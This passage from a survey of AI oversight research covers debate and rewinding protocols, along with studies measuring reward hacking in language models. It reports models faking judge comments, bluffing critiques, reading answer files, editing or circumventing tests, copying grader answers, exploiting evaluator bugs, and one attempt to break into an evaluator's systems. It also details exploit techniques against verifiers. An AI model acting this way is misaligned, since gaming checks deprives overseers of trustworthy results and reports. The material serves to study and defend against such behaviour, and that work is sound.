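Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, and a person judges whether that subclaim is true. The prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing.

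The estimator's probabilities only have to be *computationally indistinguishable* from the correct answers. Roughly, this means that no small test built from the prover's strategy can distinguish between answers drawn from these probabilities and the true answers by more than a small margin, on average over the questions. A prover that can't find the flaw in its own argument also can't exploit errors in such probabilities.

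An argument is *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. A conclusion that requires all of 99 subclaims to be true has $\rho=99$, because if exactly one randomly chosen subclaim is wrong, each is wrong with probability 1/99 but the conclusion is always wrong. A conclusion that requires only a majority is more stable. If 66 of 99 studies support a drug, at least 17 of the 66 have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho=66/17$, or about 4.

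The main theorem gives two bounds on the prover's expected total reward $V$:

1. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is $\rho$-stable, then $V\ge 1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does.
2. For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the average reward over all questions down to
$$V\le\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one, as long as $\eta$ is small enough. The second bound doesn't require stability, so a prover doesn't benefit from obfuscation even when its argument is unstable. The drawback is that an honest prover can lose if it has only unstable arguments, such as mathematical proofs in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those parts to automatic proof checkers. Their 2026 revision also corrected the definition of stability,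 which had caused an error in the main theorem, by replacing conditional probabilities with the probability of each subclaim on its own.

The estimator in the second bound is a circuit with $O(q2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2)$ gates, each of which may query the prover's strategy, where $n$ is the length of the question. For a fixed number of subclaims, this is only polynomially more computation than the prover uses, but the polynomial can be large. With $q=10$, the factor $2^{3q}$ is about a billion. If $\rho=2$ and $d=10$ as well, an honest prover is guaranteed 1/2,048, and being wrong on 10% of questions reduces the bound by only 1/20,480. For $\eta$ to be smaller than that, $1/\eta^2$ must exceed 400 million. The argument has only $10^{10}$ final steps, so checking them all would take less work than the bound on the estimator's size. That bound falls below the number of steps only in much deeper arguments,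 because it grows roughly as $4^d$ and the number of steps grows as $10^d$.

The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists and bounds its size, but the proof doesn't provide a way to train it. The proof builds the probabilities by repeatedly correcting errors that the prover could exploit, and each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain.

### Checking robust arguments by sampling

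*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. The second debater either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, which wins the debate at once, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The second debater doesn't need to know which answers are false.

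If the first debater falsely claims that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be false, so a random pick among them finds a false one at least 26% of the time. In general, each round that starts from a false claim picks a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$, so a debate of $d$ rounds catches the lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and five rounds, that is one in 1,024. About 4,700 repeated debates would catch the lie with 99% probability, whereas the complete argument, with 99 subclaims at each split, has about 9.5 billion final steps.

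This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Assuming that all the final questions are different, Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement as a black box, since finding a flaw then takes on the order of $\rho^d$ queries. Judging fragile arguments would therefore require some knowledge of how human judgement works beyond the answers people give.

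Debate also assumes that one of the two systems argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the black-box answers change. The judge questions a single AI system and restores it to a saved state after each question, so it has no memory of earlier questions and can't adapt its answers to one another. In Barnes and Christiano's earlier debates, a debater could similarly question a saved copy of the opponent to expose ambiguous statements.

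Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on circuits that made up to $2^{26}$ (67 million) calls to a classifier of handwritten digits. The judge needed a median of about 76 calls. At the largest size, after a one-time preparation step, the check took an eighth as long as running the computation directly. The method fails if the system can store information somewhere the judge doesn't reset.

### What happens in training

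These theorems are about arguments with an agreed structure, but real judges make errors that a system can learn to exploit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, using other language models, most of them larger, as judges. In 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, but the judges accepted more and more answers. One model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% under a judge three times its size, and by then the judge accepted almost every answer.

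Larger judges from the same family were harder to exploit, but even the best one, with about 15 times as many parameters as the model it judged, went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%. It also accepted a solution from a slightly larger model that worked out 5, 8 and 28 correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41. How heavily a judge was exploited followed its accuracy more closely than the gap between judge and model, although 12 combinations are too few to separate the two with confidence.

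Adding a critic can help a weaker judge. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

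In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and mostly stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because without correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

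Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that the judge makes similar errors on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, fooling the judge stays about equally difficult as problems get harder, so it becomes easier relative to solving them.

The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players.

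Another test used a weaker judge, with its hidden reasoning switched off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level that the stronger judge had achieved without a reply.

The judge was also hard to persuade of the truth. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that, without training on debates, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

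People seem to gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy was about 50% after people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be defending either statement. Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still low for a judge whose verdicts would train an AI system.

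Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. Combining several human judges in a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges improved their accuracy significantly, even with more judges. In groups of similar AI judges that discussed the answer, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern.

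## How often language models exploit loopholes as tasks get harder

In the toy model, a search switches to the exploit once the task becomes harder than the exploit. Researchers have tested whether language models behave this way by planting loopholes in tasks, then making either the loophole harder to exploit or the task harder to solve. The results mostly go in the predicted direction, but models differ so much on identical tasks that effort can't be the only factor.

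### Making the exploit harder

In one experiment from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 24,000 mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct final answers. They also put a hint in the question that gave away the answer. One version of the hint stated the answer, such as 12, while others gave a calculation of one to three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3.

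With the plain hint, the model reached almost the full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic delayed this, but the model still ended up close to the full reward in every version, because even three steps of arithmetic are much easier than most of the problems. The experiment didn't test an exploit as hard as the task, so it doesn't show whether the model would then have learned to solve the problems instead.

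Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied how hard the exploit was for models that had already finished training. Five models played Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, and could also browse folders in which one file contained the answer. Software recorded every time a model read that file, so nobody had to judge whether it had cheated. Each model played 30 times at each of six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the file's location. At the next, the model had to list the contents of its own folder, and after that the file was one and then two folders down, among decoys. At the hardest level the file was also encrypted, with the key in another folder.

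Exploits became steadily rarer as the file became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, always read the file when they knew where it was, and never when they would have had to search for it. The counts don't show whether models chose not to search or searched and failed. The easiest level is also a doubtful measure of cheating, since a player might reasonably open a file pointed out in the instructions.

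A model has to find an exploit only once. In another test, Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering everything from earlier games, and repeated this 20 times per model. The models often needed several games to discover the file, but once they had used it they almost always used it again. Honest play takes as much work in the tenth game as in the first, so over many games, exploiting a loophole can be easier than playing honestly even if finding it is harder than winning any single game.

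*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives models tasks closer to ordinary office work, such as cleaning data or searching logs. It counts exploits such as tampering with the grader, skipping required steps or copying leaked answers. In one task, a model has to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls (commands that the model runs on a computer). OpenAI's o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. When o3 couldn't access that file, it completed the task without cheating.

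Across 13 models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% when Thaman removed such files, randomised intermediate outputs, verified each step and protected the grader. The success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after), so these defences barely hindered legitimate solutions. Some of them remove an exploit entirely rather than making it harder to use. The exploit rate also includes only exploits that the benchmark's rules detect.

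### Detecting exploits by how little reasoning they need

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* found that the length of a model's written reasoning is a poor measure of its effort, because a model that has copied an answer can still write a page of plausible working. In one example, the question asked how many carrots a chess knight could earn by moving around a board, and the number printed before the question, 0, was also the answer. The model worked out 2, said this needed checking, and then answered 0.

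The detection method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer early:

1. Keep only the first part of the written reasoning, say 10%.
2. Force a final answer and record whether it earns the reward. In mathematics, do this five times and take the average.
3. Repeat with longer and longer parts of the reasoning.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

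Suppose an honest model can't give the right answer until it has 90% of its reasoning, while a cheating model can give it after 10%. The area is then about 0.1 for the honest model and 0.9 for the cheating one. TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the average for the same model before training.

The researchers compared TRACE with asking a much larger model to read the reasoning and look for cheating. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of exploits a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. For a small model trained on mathematics problems with hints, TRACE scored close to 1 and the larger model about 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1.

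TRACE works only if the exploit is easier than the task. When an exploit takes as much reasoning as the task, the reward becomes available equally late and the two curves look alike. Reading the reasoning may work better in that case. The larger model often missed the use of plain hints but caught the use of hints that required a calculation, because the cheating model had to write the calculation down.

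TRACE can also flag honest answers, because a model may settle on an answer to a multiple-choice question before it writes anything, and some models keep reasoning long after they have reached the answer. If the model already exploits hints before training, the threshold starts too high and TRACE misses later exploits. The researchers expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to delay the rewarded answer, but they did not test this.

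### Making the task harder

Roth and colleagues also made the games harder without changing the available exploits. They reduced the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of discs in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and increased the number of random moves used to scramble the 15-puzzle (a sliding-tile game) from 5 to 50. Each game had an answer file and a bug that a model could find by reading the game's code. Five models played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for a total of 750 plays. For most models and games, the share of plays in which the model used an exploit rose with each level.

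In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. The bug allowed a larger disc on a smaller one, so a player could finish in $2n-1$ moves by moving all the discs except the largest to the spare peg, moving the largest to its destination, and then putting the others back on top in the right order.

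| Discs | Fewest moves under the rules | Fewest moves with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 |
| 6 | 63 | 11 |
| 7 | 127 | 13 |

Using the bug takes fewer moves at every level, so a player trying only to minimize moves would use it from the start. But a model has to read the code to find the bug, which is hardly worth the trouble to save two moves but well worth it to save 114.

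Allowing fewer guesses makes Wordle harder by making an honest game more likely to end in defeat, not by making it longer. In one game with only two guesses, a model read the code and noticed that the program padded short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to exploit this, then looked for an answer file and opened it.

Ten games are too few to measure any single rate well. If a model's true rate were 50%, the measured rate would fall below 30% or above 70% about one time in ten. The instructions also allowed the models to use the folders and did not forbid reading particular files, so a model might have opened the answer file while just exploring. In a separate test, explicitly banning hacks and unintended behaviour made exploits less common but did not eliminate them.

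Thaman wrote a standard and a hard version of each office task. The hard versions have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more decoys and hidden checks, but allow the same exploits. Among models that finished without an exploit, the median number of tool calls rose from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The table gives the factor by which the odds of an exploit increased for eight of them.

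| Model | Standard | Hard | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 4.7 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 2.2 times |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 1.9 times |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 1.8 times |

For the random search described earlier, the odds of an exploit are $C_h/C_e$, honest effort divided by exploit effort. If tool calls measure effort and the exploits stayed equally hard, the odds should rise by a factor of 23/12, or about 1.9. For the seven models with the highest rates, the odds rose by factors between 1.8 and 2.2. This agreement may be partly luck, since models don't search at random and tool calls are a crude measure of effort.

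The odds rose faster for models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks. Thaman concludes that training suppresses exploits in these models only while honest work remains manageable. But these models' figures depend on very few exploits. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3's standard rate runs from 0.1% to 2.6%, so its odds might only have doubled too. Neither Claude model's increase is statistically significant on its own. The evidence for a general effect is that all 13 rates rose, which would happen about once in 8,000 times if each were equally likely to rise or fall.

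Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, with each step using the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, somewhat more common at three or four, and much more common at five, after which the rate levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can't confirm that its honest work is good enough. As in Wordle with two guesses, uncertainty about whether honest work will pass may matter as much as the amount of work. However, each model attempted only five chains of each length.

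In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, reward hacking was less common when the dataset was larger. AI judges classified 70.7% of submissions as reward hacking when the dataset had 100 rows, 52.7% at 10,000 rows and 47.9% at 100,000. Larger datasets may reduce reward hacking by making genuine patterns easier to learn.

Using more computation doesn't necessarily make models exploit loopholes less often. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models were given examples and had to infer a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east." Some instead listed each train's direction, which the checker accepted. This shortcut became more common as the puzzles became more complex and as models used more computation to answer.

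### Tasks with no honest solution

A task can also be so hard that no honest solution exists. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks. The instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. The benchmark includes 349 tasks based on real software bugs and 103 shorter programming problems. Each has a *one-off* version, in which one test requires a wrong result, and a *conflicting* version, in which two tests contradict each other.

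GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the shorter one-off problems. It may have cheated less on the conflicting software tasks because they are harder to exploit. A program can pass a one-off test just by returning the wrong result for one input. Passing conflicting tests requires something more elaborate, unless the model edits the tests, which the instructions forbid. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that registered as equal to any piece of text.

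Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks. None of these versions can be solved honestly, so only cheating can get harder as the tasks do, which would explain why the result seems to contradict the other experiments. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a large program, a model may have to understand a lot of code before it can cheat, but they don't test this explanation.

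A model that can't do a task honestly can stop and report the problem instead of cheating. On the shorter conflicting problems, the strictest instructions told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. This wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but only reduced o3's to 33%. On the conflicting software tasks, Zhong and colleagues also let models end a task by flagging it for a person. This reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The exploits were as easy as before in these tests, but the models had a better alternative.

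In a small experiment in *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), newer models almost never edited protected tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each worked under various conditions on seven ImpossibleBench tasks whose tests conflict with the specification. No model edited the tests in the 150 valid runs without a false claim of permission. In another 52 runs, a forged message said that the person in charge had authorised the edit, and models edited the tests three times.

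Under that forged message, GPT-5.6 Sol edited the tests in none of seven runs when it had to write out each change in a special format, and in two of seven when it had ordinary editing tools. This fits the idea that models use exploits more often when they are easier, but a difference of two runs could easily be chance, and the ordinary tools also gave the model other new abilities.

Zhang's results aren't directly comparable with the 54% for GPT-5. Zhang told the models from the start that the tests contradicted each other, and counted only edits to the tests, whereas ImpossibleBench counts any way of passing them. Still, the experiment shows that capable models can leave an available exploit unused even when the task is impossible.

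Models can also react very differently to an impossible task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once set up a hacking test incorrectly, making it unsolvable. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model taking the test ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

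A model usually discovers how hard a task is by failing at it. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for signs of this inside three models. They extracted a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to things going badly, using everyday stories with no cheating in them. The pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated, and on impossible or difficult programming tasks it also grew stronger in the turns before a model cheated.

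Moderately weakening the pattern reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B, which suggests that the pattern helps cause cheating in that model. Weakening it further made the model interpret failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so a model can show the pattern and still fail honestly.

### Different models on the same tasks

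In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results from testing many models on the same 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, followed by three other OpenAI models and then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

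Some of this range may come from differences in skill, since the same task can be harder for one model than another. But skill doesn't explain the differences Roth and colleagues found when they tested 12 models on games with a hidden answer file. o3 won 74% of the games it played without cheating, the highest rate of any model, yet it used an exploit in 29% of runs. GPT-5.4 mini had more to gain from cheating, since it won only 34% of its honest games, the lowest rate, but it never opened the file.

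The rate of exploitation depends on the combination of model, exploit and instructions, so a low rate for one kind of exploit doesn't guarantee a low rate for another. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer files either, but it exploited bugs in the games' code in 28% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the 62.8% rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, edited the protected tests in only one of its 54 runs in Zhang's experiment.

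Training is a likely source of the differences between models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model, but developers trained V3 further mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. On Thaman's standard tasks, V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, so the odds of an exploit were about 27 times as high for R1-Zero. Making the tasks harder changed the odds much less for every model with a measurable exploit rate on the standard tasks. The comparison between V3 and R1-Zero can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because other parts of their training differed too.

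Greater capability alone doesn't seem to explain the shortcut in the train puzzles. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* found it in models such as GPT-5, whose training rewarded answers that passed an automatic check, but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which had no such training. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests. It saw no clear trend with capability and attributes much of the variation to training methods.

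CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also found large differences between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next-best model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% to 78% for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Opus 5.5 cheated more than twice as often as in Gray Swan's scenarios, so neither rate reliably predicts how often it would cheat on a new task.

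Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents may have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% per opportunity would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

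## Repairing automatic checkers against exploits

Thaman's defences made exploits much rarer in office tasks, but a person had to design each defence. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had AI models design defences instead.

The researchers first looked for loopholes in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an AI agent works at a computer's command line and a script checks the result. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each check without doing the task. The models could read the task description but not the script. An AI judge classified 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. The models had exploited 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and agreed with the judge every time.

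Many tasks had several loopholes. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents faked the software package, others faked the running program, and others faked the tool that reports the resolutions. Closing one of these loopholes would leave the other two open.

### The hacker-fixer loop

To find and close loopholes one after another, Zhong and colleagues used three AI agents: a *hacker*, a *fixer* and a *solver*. The procedure for each task is:

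1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the task is unsuitable and the procedure ends.
2. The hacker tries up to three times to pass without doing the task, with notes on its earlier failures. If every attempt fails, the procedure ends and the verifier counts as robust.
3. The fixer studies the successful exploit and edits the verifier to block it.
4. The solver attempts the task honestly under the new verifier. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.
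5. The procedure returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds of attack.

The solver is there because a verifier that rejects everything is impossible to exploit and also useless.

Two additions help the hacker find exploits and the fixer repair them. In the first eight rounds, the hacker can read the verifier's code, which is normally hidden from an agent doing the task. Fixers can also put general repairs in a shared store for fixers of other tasks to copy.

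The researchers ran the loop on two benchmarks, using the small model Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then attacked the repaired verifiers with stronger models, which couldn't see the code. In some attacks, they gave the models a hint describing an exploit that others had already published.

KernelBench tasks involve writing programs that run fast on graphics processors, and the score is the speedup over a reference program. All 100 KernelBench tasks in this experiment share one verifier, so the researchers tested the repairs on a single task. They also used 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which are more varied.

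| Share that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks with hints | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, attacks without hints | 61% | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The 98% figure for honest attempts on the repaired KernelBench depends on a correction made after the loop had ended. During the loop, the researchers had saved time by using a fixed reference solution instead of an AI solver. That solution never called the standard function for loading custom code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking the function, and the final verifier rejected every honest program from both models. After the researchers showed the fixer one rejected program, it relaxed two checks. This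 restored honest solutions without letting any of the test attacks through. On a version from the fifth round, however, the same relaxation raised the success rate of attacks without hints from 0% to 61%.

An AI solver tested every patch on Terminal Bench, but the verifiers still became too strict. One new check compared a statistics program's calculations with a reference, and it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different method.

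Repairs transferred well between tasks with the same test software. On KernelBench, fixers working on 45 tasks made 171 additions to the shared store. The final verifier for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. One of these repairs ran the reference program and the submission in separate processes, and another made the test inputs unpredictable. On Terminal Bench, where tasks have less in common, attacks without hints succeeded 17% of the time with the shared store and 24% without it.

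Zhong and colleagues estimate that they spent about $5,000 on AI models for all the runs, including comparisons and final tests. The main KernelBench experiments also used eight high-end graphics processors for about 48 hours. That is cheap for a benchmark that many developers use, but a designer would have to pay again whenever the tasks or the attackers changed.

### What failed attacks establish

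Exploiting a verifier takes at most as much effort as any successful attack on it took. Failed attacks don't establish a minimum effort, because the attackers may have missed an easy route.

Failed attempts do support a statistical claim about the same attacker. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ attempts all fail with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

On the repaired KernelBench task, all 49 of Gemini's attacks without hints failed. With 95% confidence, this rules out a success rate above about 6%. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 61% chance of all 49 failing. At that rate, a training run with 100,000 attempts would exploit the checker about 1,000 times.

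Even this limited claim doesn't hold for other attackers. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the hacker couldn't read the verifier and fixers couldn't share repairs. The loop ended early, with the verifier counted as robust after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of attacks without hints, the same rate as before the repairs.

In the full version, by contrast, the hacker was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped the run after 14 rounds, even though the test attacks had all failed since the eighth round. Some of the 14 rounds only copied shared repairs. In one exploit, the hacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts by attackers who couldn't read the verifier used this idea.

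The test attacks on KernelBench were also fixed in advance. The models wrote their programs once, and the researchers scored the same programs against each version of the verifier. This is a fair test of an attacker who gets no feedback, but in reinforcement learning each reward shows the model whether its last attempt passed.

A search that finds no exploits in a task can still miss some, as happened with Terminal Bench. The original audit found exploits in 28 of the 77 tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received hints about eight exploits that people had discovered, at least one of them worked on every task. After the repairs, at least one still worked on 92% of tasks, or 87% excluding runs that an AI judge considered honest. The most effective exploit left a program running in the background to interfere with the tests later, and the repairs reduced its success rate only from 87% to 73%.

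Some repairs backfired, as the new wargame rules did with Eurisko. When the hacker on Terminal Bench couldn't read the verifiers but fixers could share repairs, the success rate of attacks with hints rose from 43% to 51%, not counting honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never tried the kind of exploit these attacks used, so the repairs didn't block it, and the added test code gave attackers more to exploit.

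They expect the loop to work better when the hacker and the system in training come from the same generation of models, because the two should find similar exploits. This is plausible at the start of training, but the system can change a lot as it learns, so developers would have to keep updating the hacker. The researchers also found tasks that patching cannot fix. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the result looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

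A proof that a checker is hard to exploit would have to cover every possible attack. Even digital signatures, which are far simpler than a typical test environment, have no security proof that avoids unproven assumptions.

### Exploits in numerical optimisation

In numerical optimisation, a search for good answers can also exploit errors in the evaluator. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs, has a language model rewrite the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user supplies. If a numerical error raises the score, AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that exploit it.

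Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and described a "cheating phenomenon" in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. In their first problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that scores well on a formula containing integrals. Computers often estimate an integral from the function's values at selected points, and the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a function that is 0 at each of 1,000 sample points and 1 everywhere else has an area of 1 over a unit interval, but the estimate is 0. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score.

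The researchers later recommended allowing only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose integrals are simple sums. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on several related problems.

They made similar changes elsewhere:

- To count how often points lie exactly on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. A computer can check these exactly, but some valid arrangements don't fit on a whole-number grid, so the restriction also excludes some honest solutions.
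- In a search for cylinders that all touch one another, nearly parallel cylinders could exploit rounding errors by meeting extremely far away. The evaluator therefore required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube.
- In a search for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others, AlphaEvolve tried moving some points very close together or very far apart. Scoring the ratios between distances stopped this. It then found polygons with three equally distant corners for each corner, but none with four.
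- For a three-dimensional version of the problem of moving a sofa round a corner, they estimated the volume of the best shape at 1.84 but claimed only 1.81, the part they could verify rigorously.

Exact checks matter most when records differ by tiny amounts. One standard test problem is packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, while those of two similar systems ignore errors of up to $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. One of these two systems, described in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), found a packing that needed the tolerance to pass. Shrinking every radius by $10^{-8}$ made the packing valid and reduced the sum by $2.6\times10^{-7}$. Its lead over AlphaEvolve's packing was more than 400 times this reduction, so the record was genuine, but a smaller lead might have been due only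 to the tolerance.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a checker that allows no error and shares no code with the program it checks, so a bug in the program's calculations can't also make the checker miss the mistake.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of AlphaEvolve's documentation, warns about leaked test data and floating-point errors, which arise because computers round most numbers. It recommends fixing the random seed, so that a program can't get a better score by luck, and then testing the highest-scoring programs on held-out data. This test is needed partly because a program can adapt to the fixed seed. However, held-out data becomes less useful if designers keep using it to choose between programs.

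Google Cloud also recommends rejecting programs that finish suspiciously fast, since they may contain stored answers, and keeping the scoring code where the model can't see it. Hiding the code only makes a loophole harder to find, while exact arithmetic removes it.

### Machine-checked proofs

Even an exact evaluator confirms only a particular object, such as one packing. For general mathematical claims, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that an AI method needs either a computer-checkable proof or an expert to certify the result.

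Lean is a widely used language for proofs of the first kind. Its *kernel*, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It applies the same check however elegant the proof is and however it was found. To get an invalid proof accepted, a system has to exploit a fault in the kernel or in the software around it.

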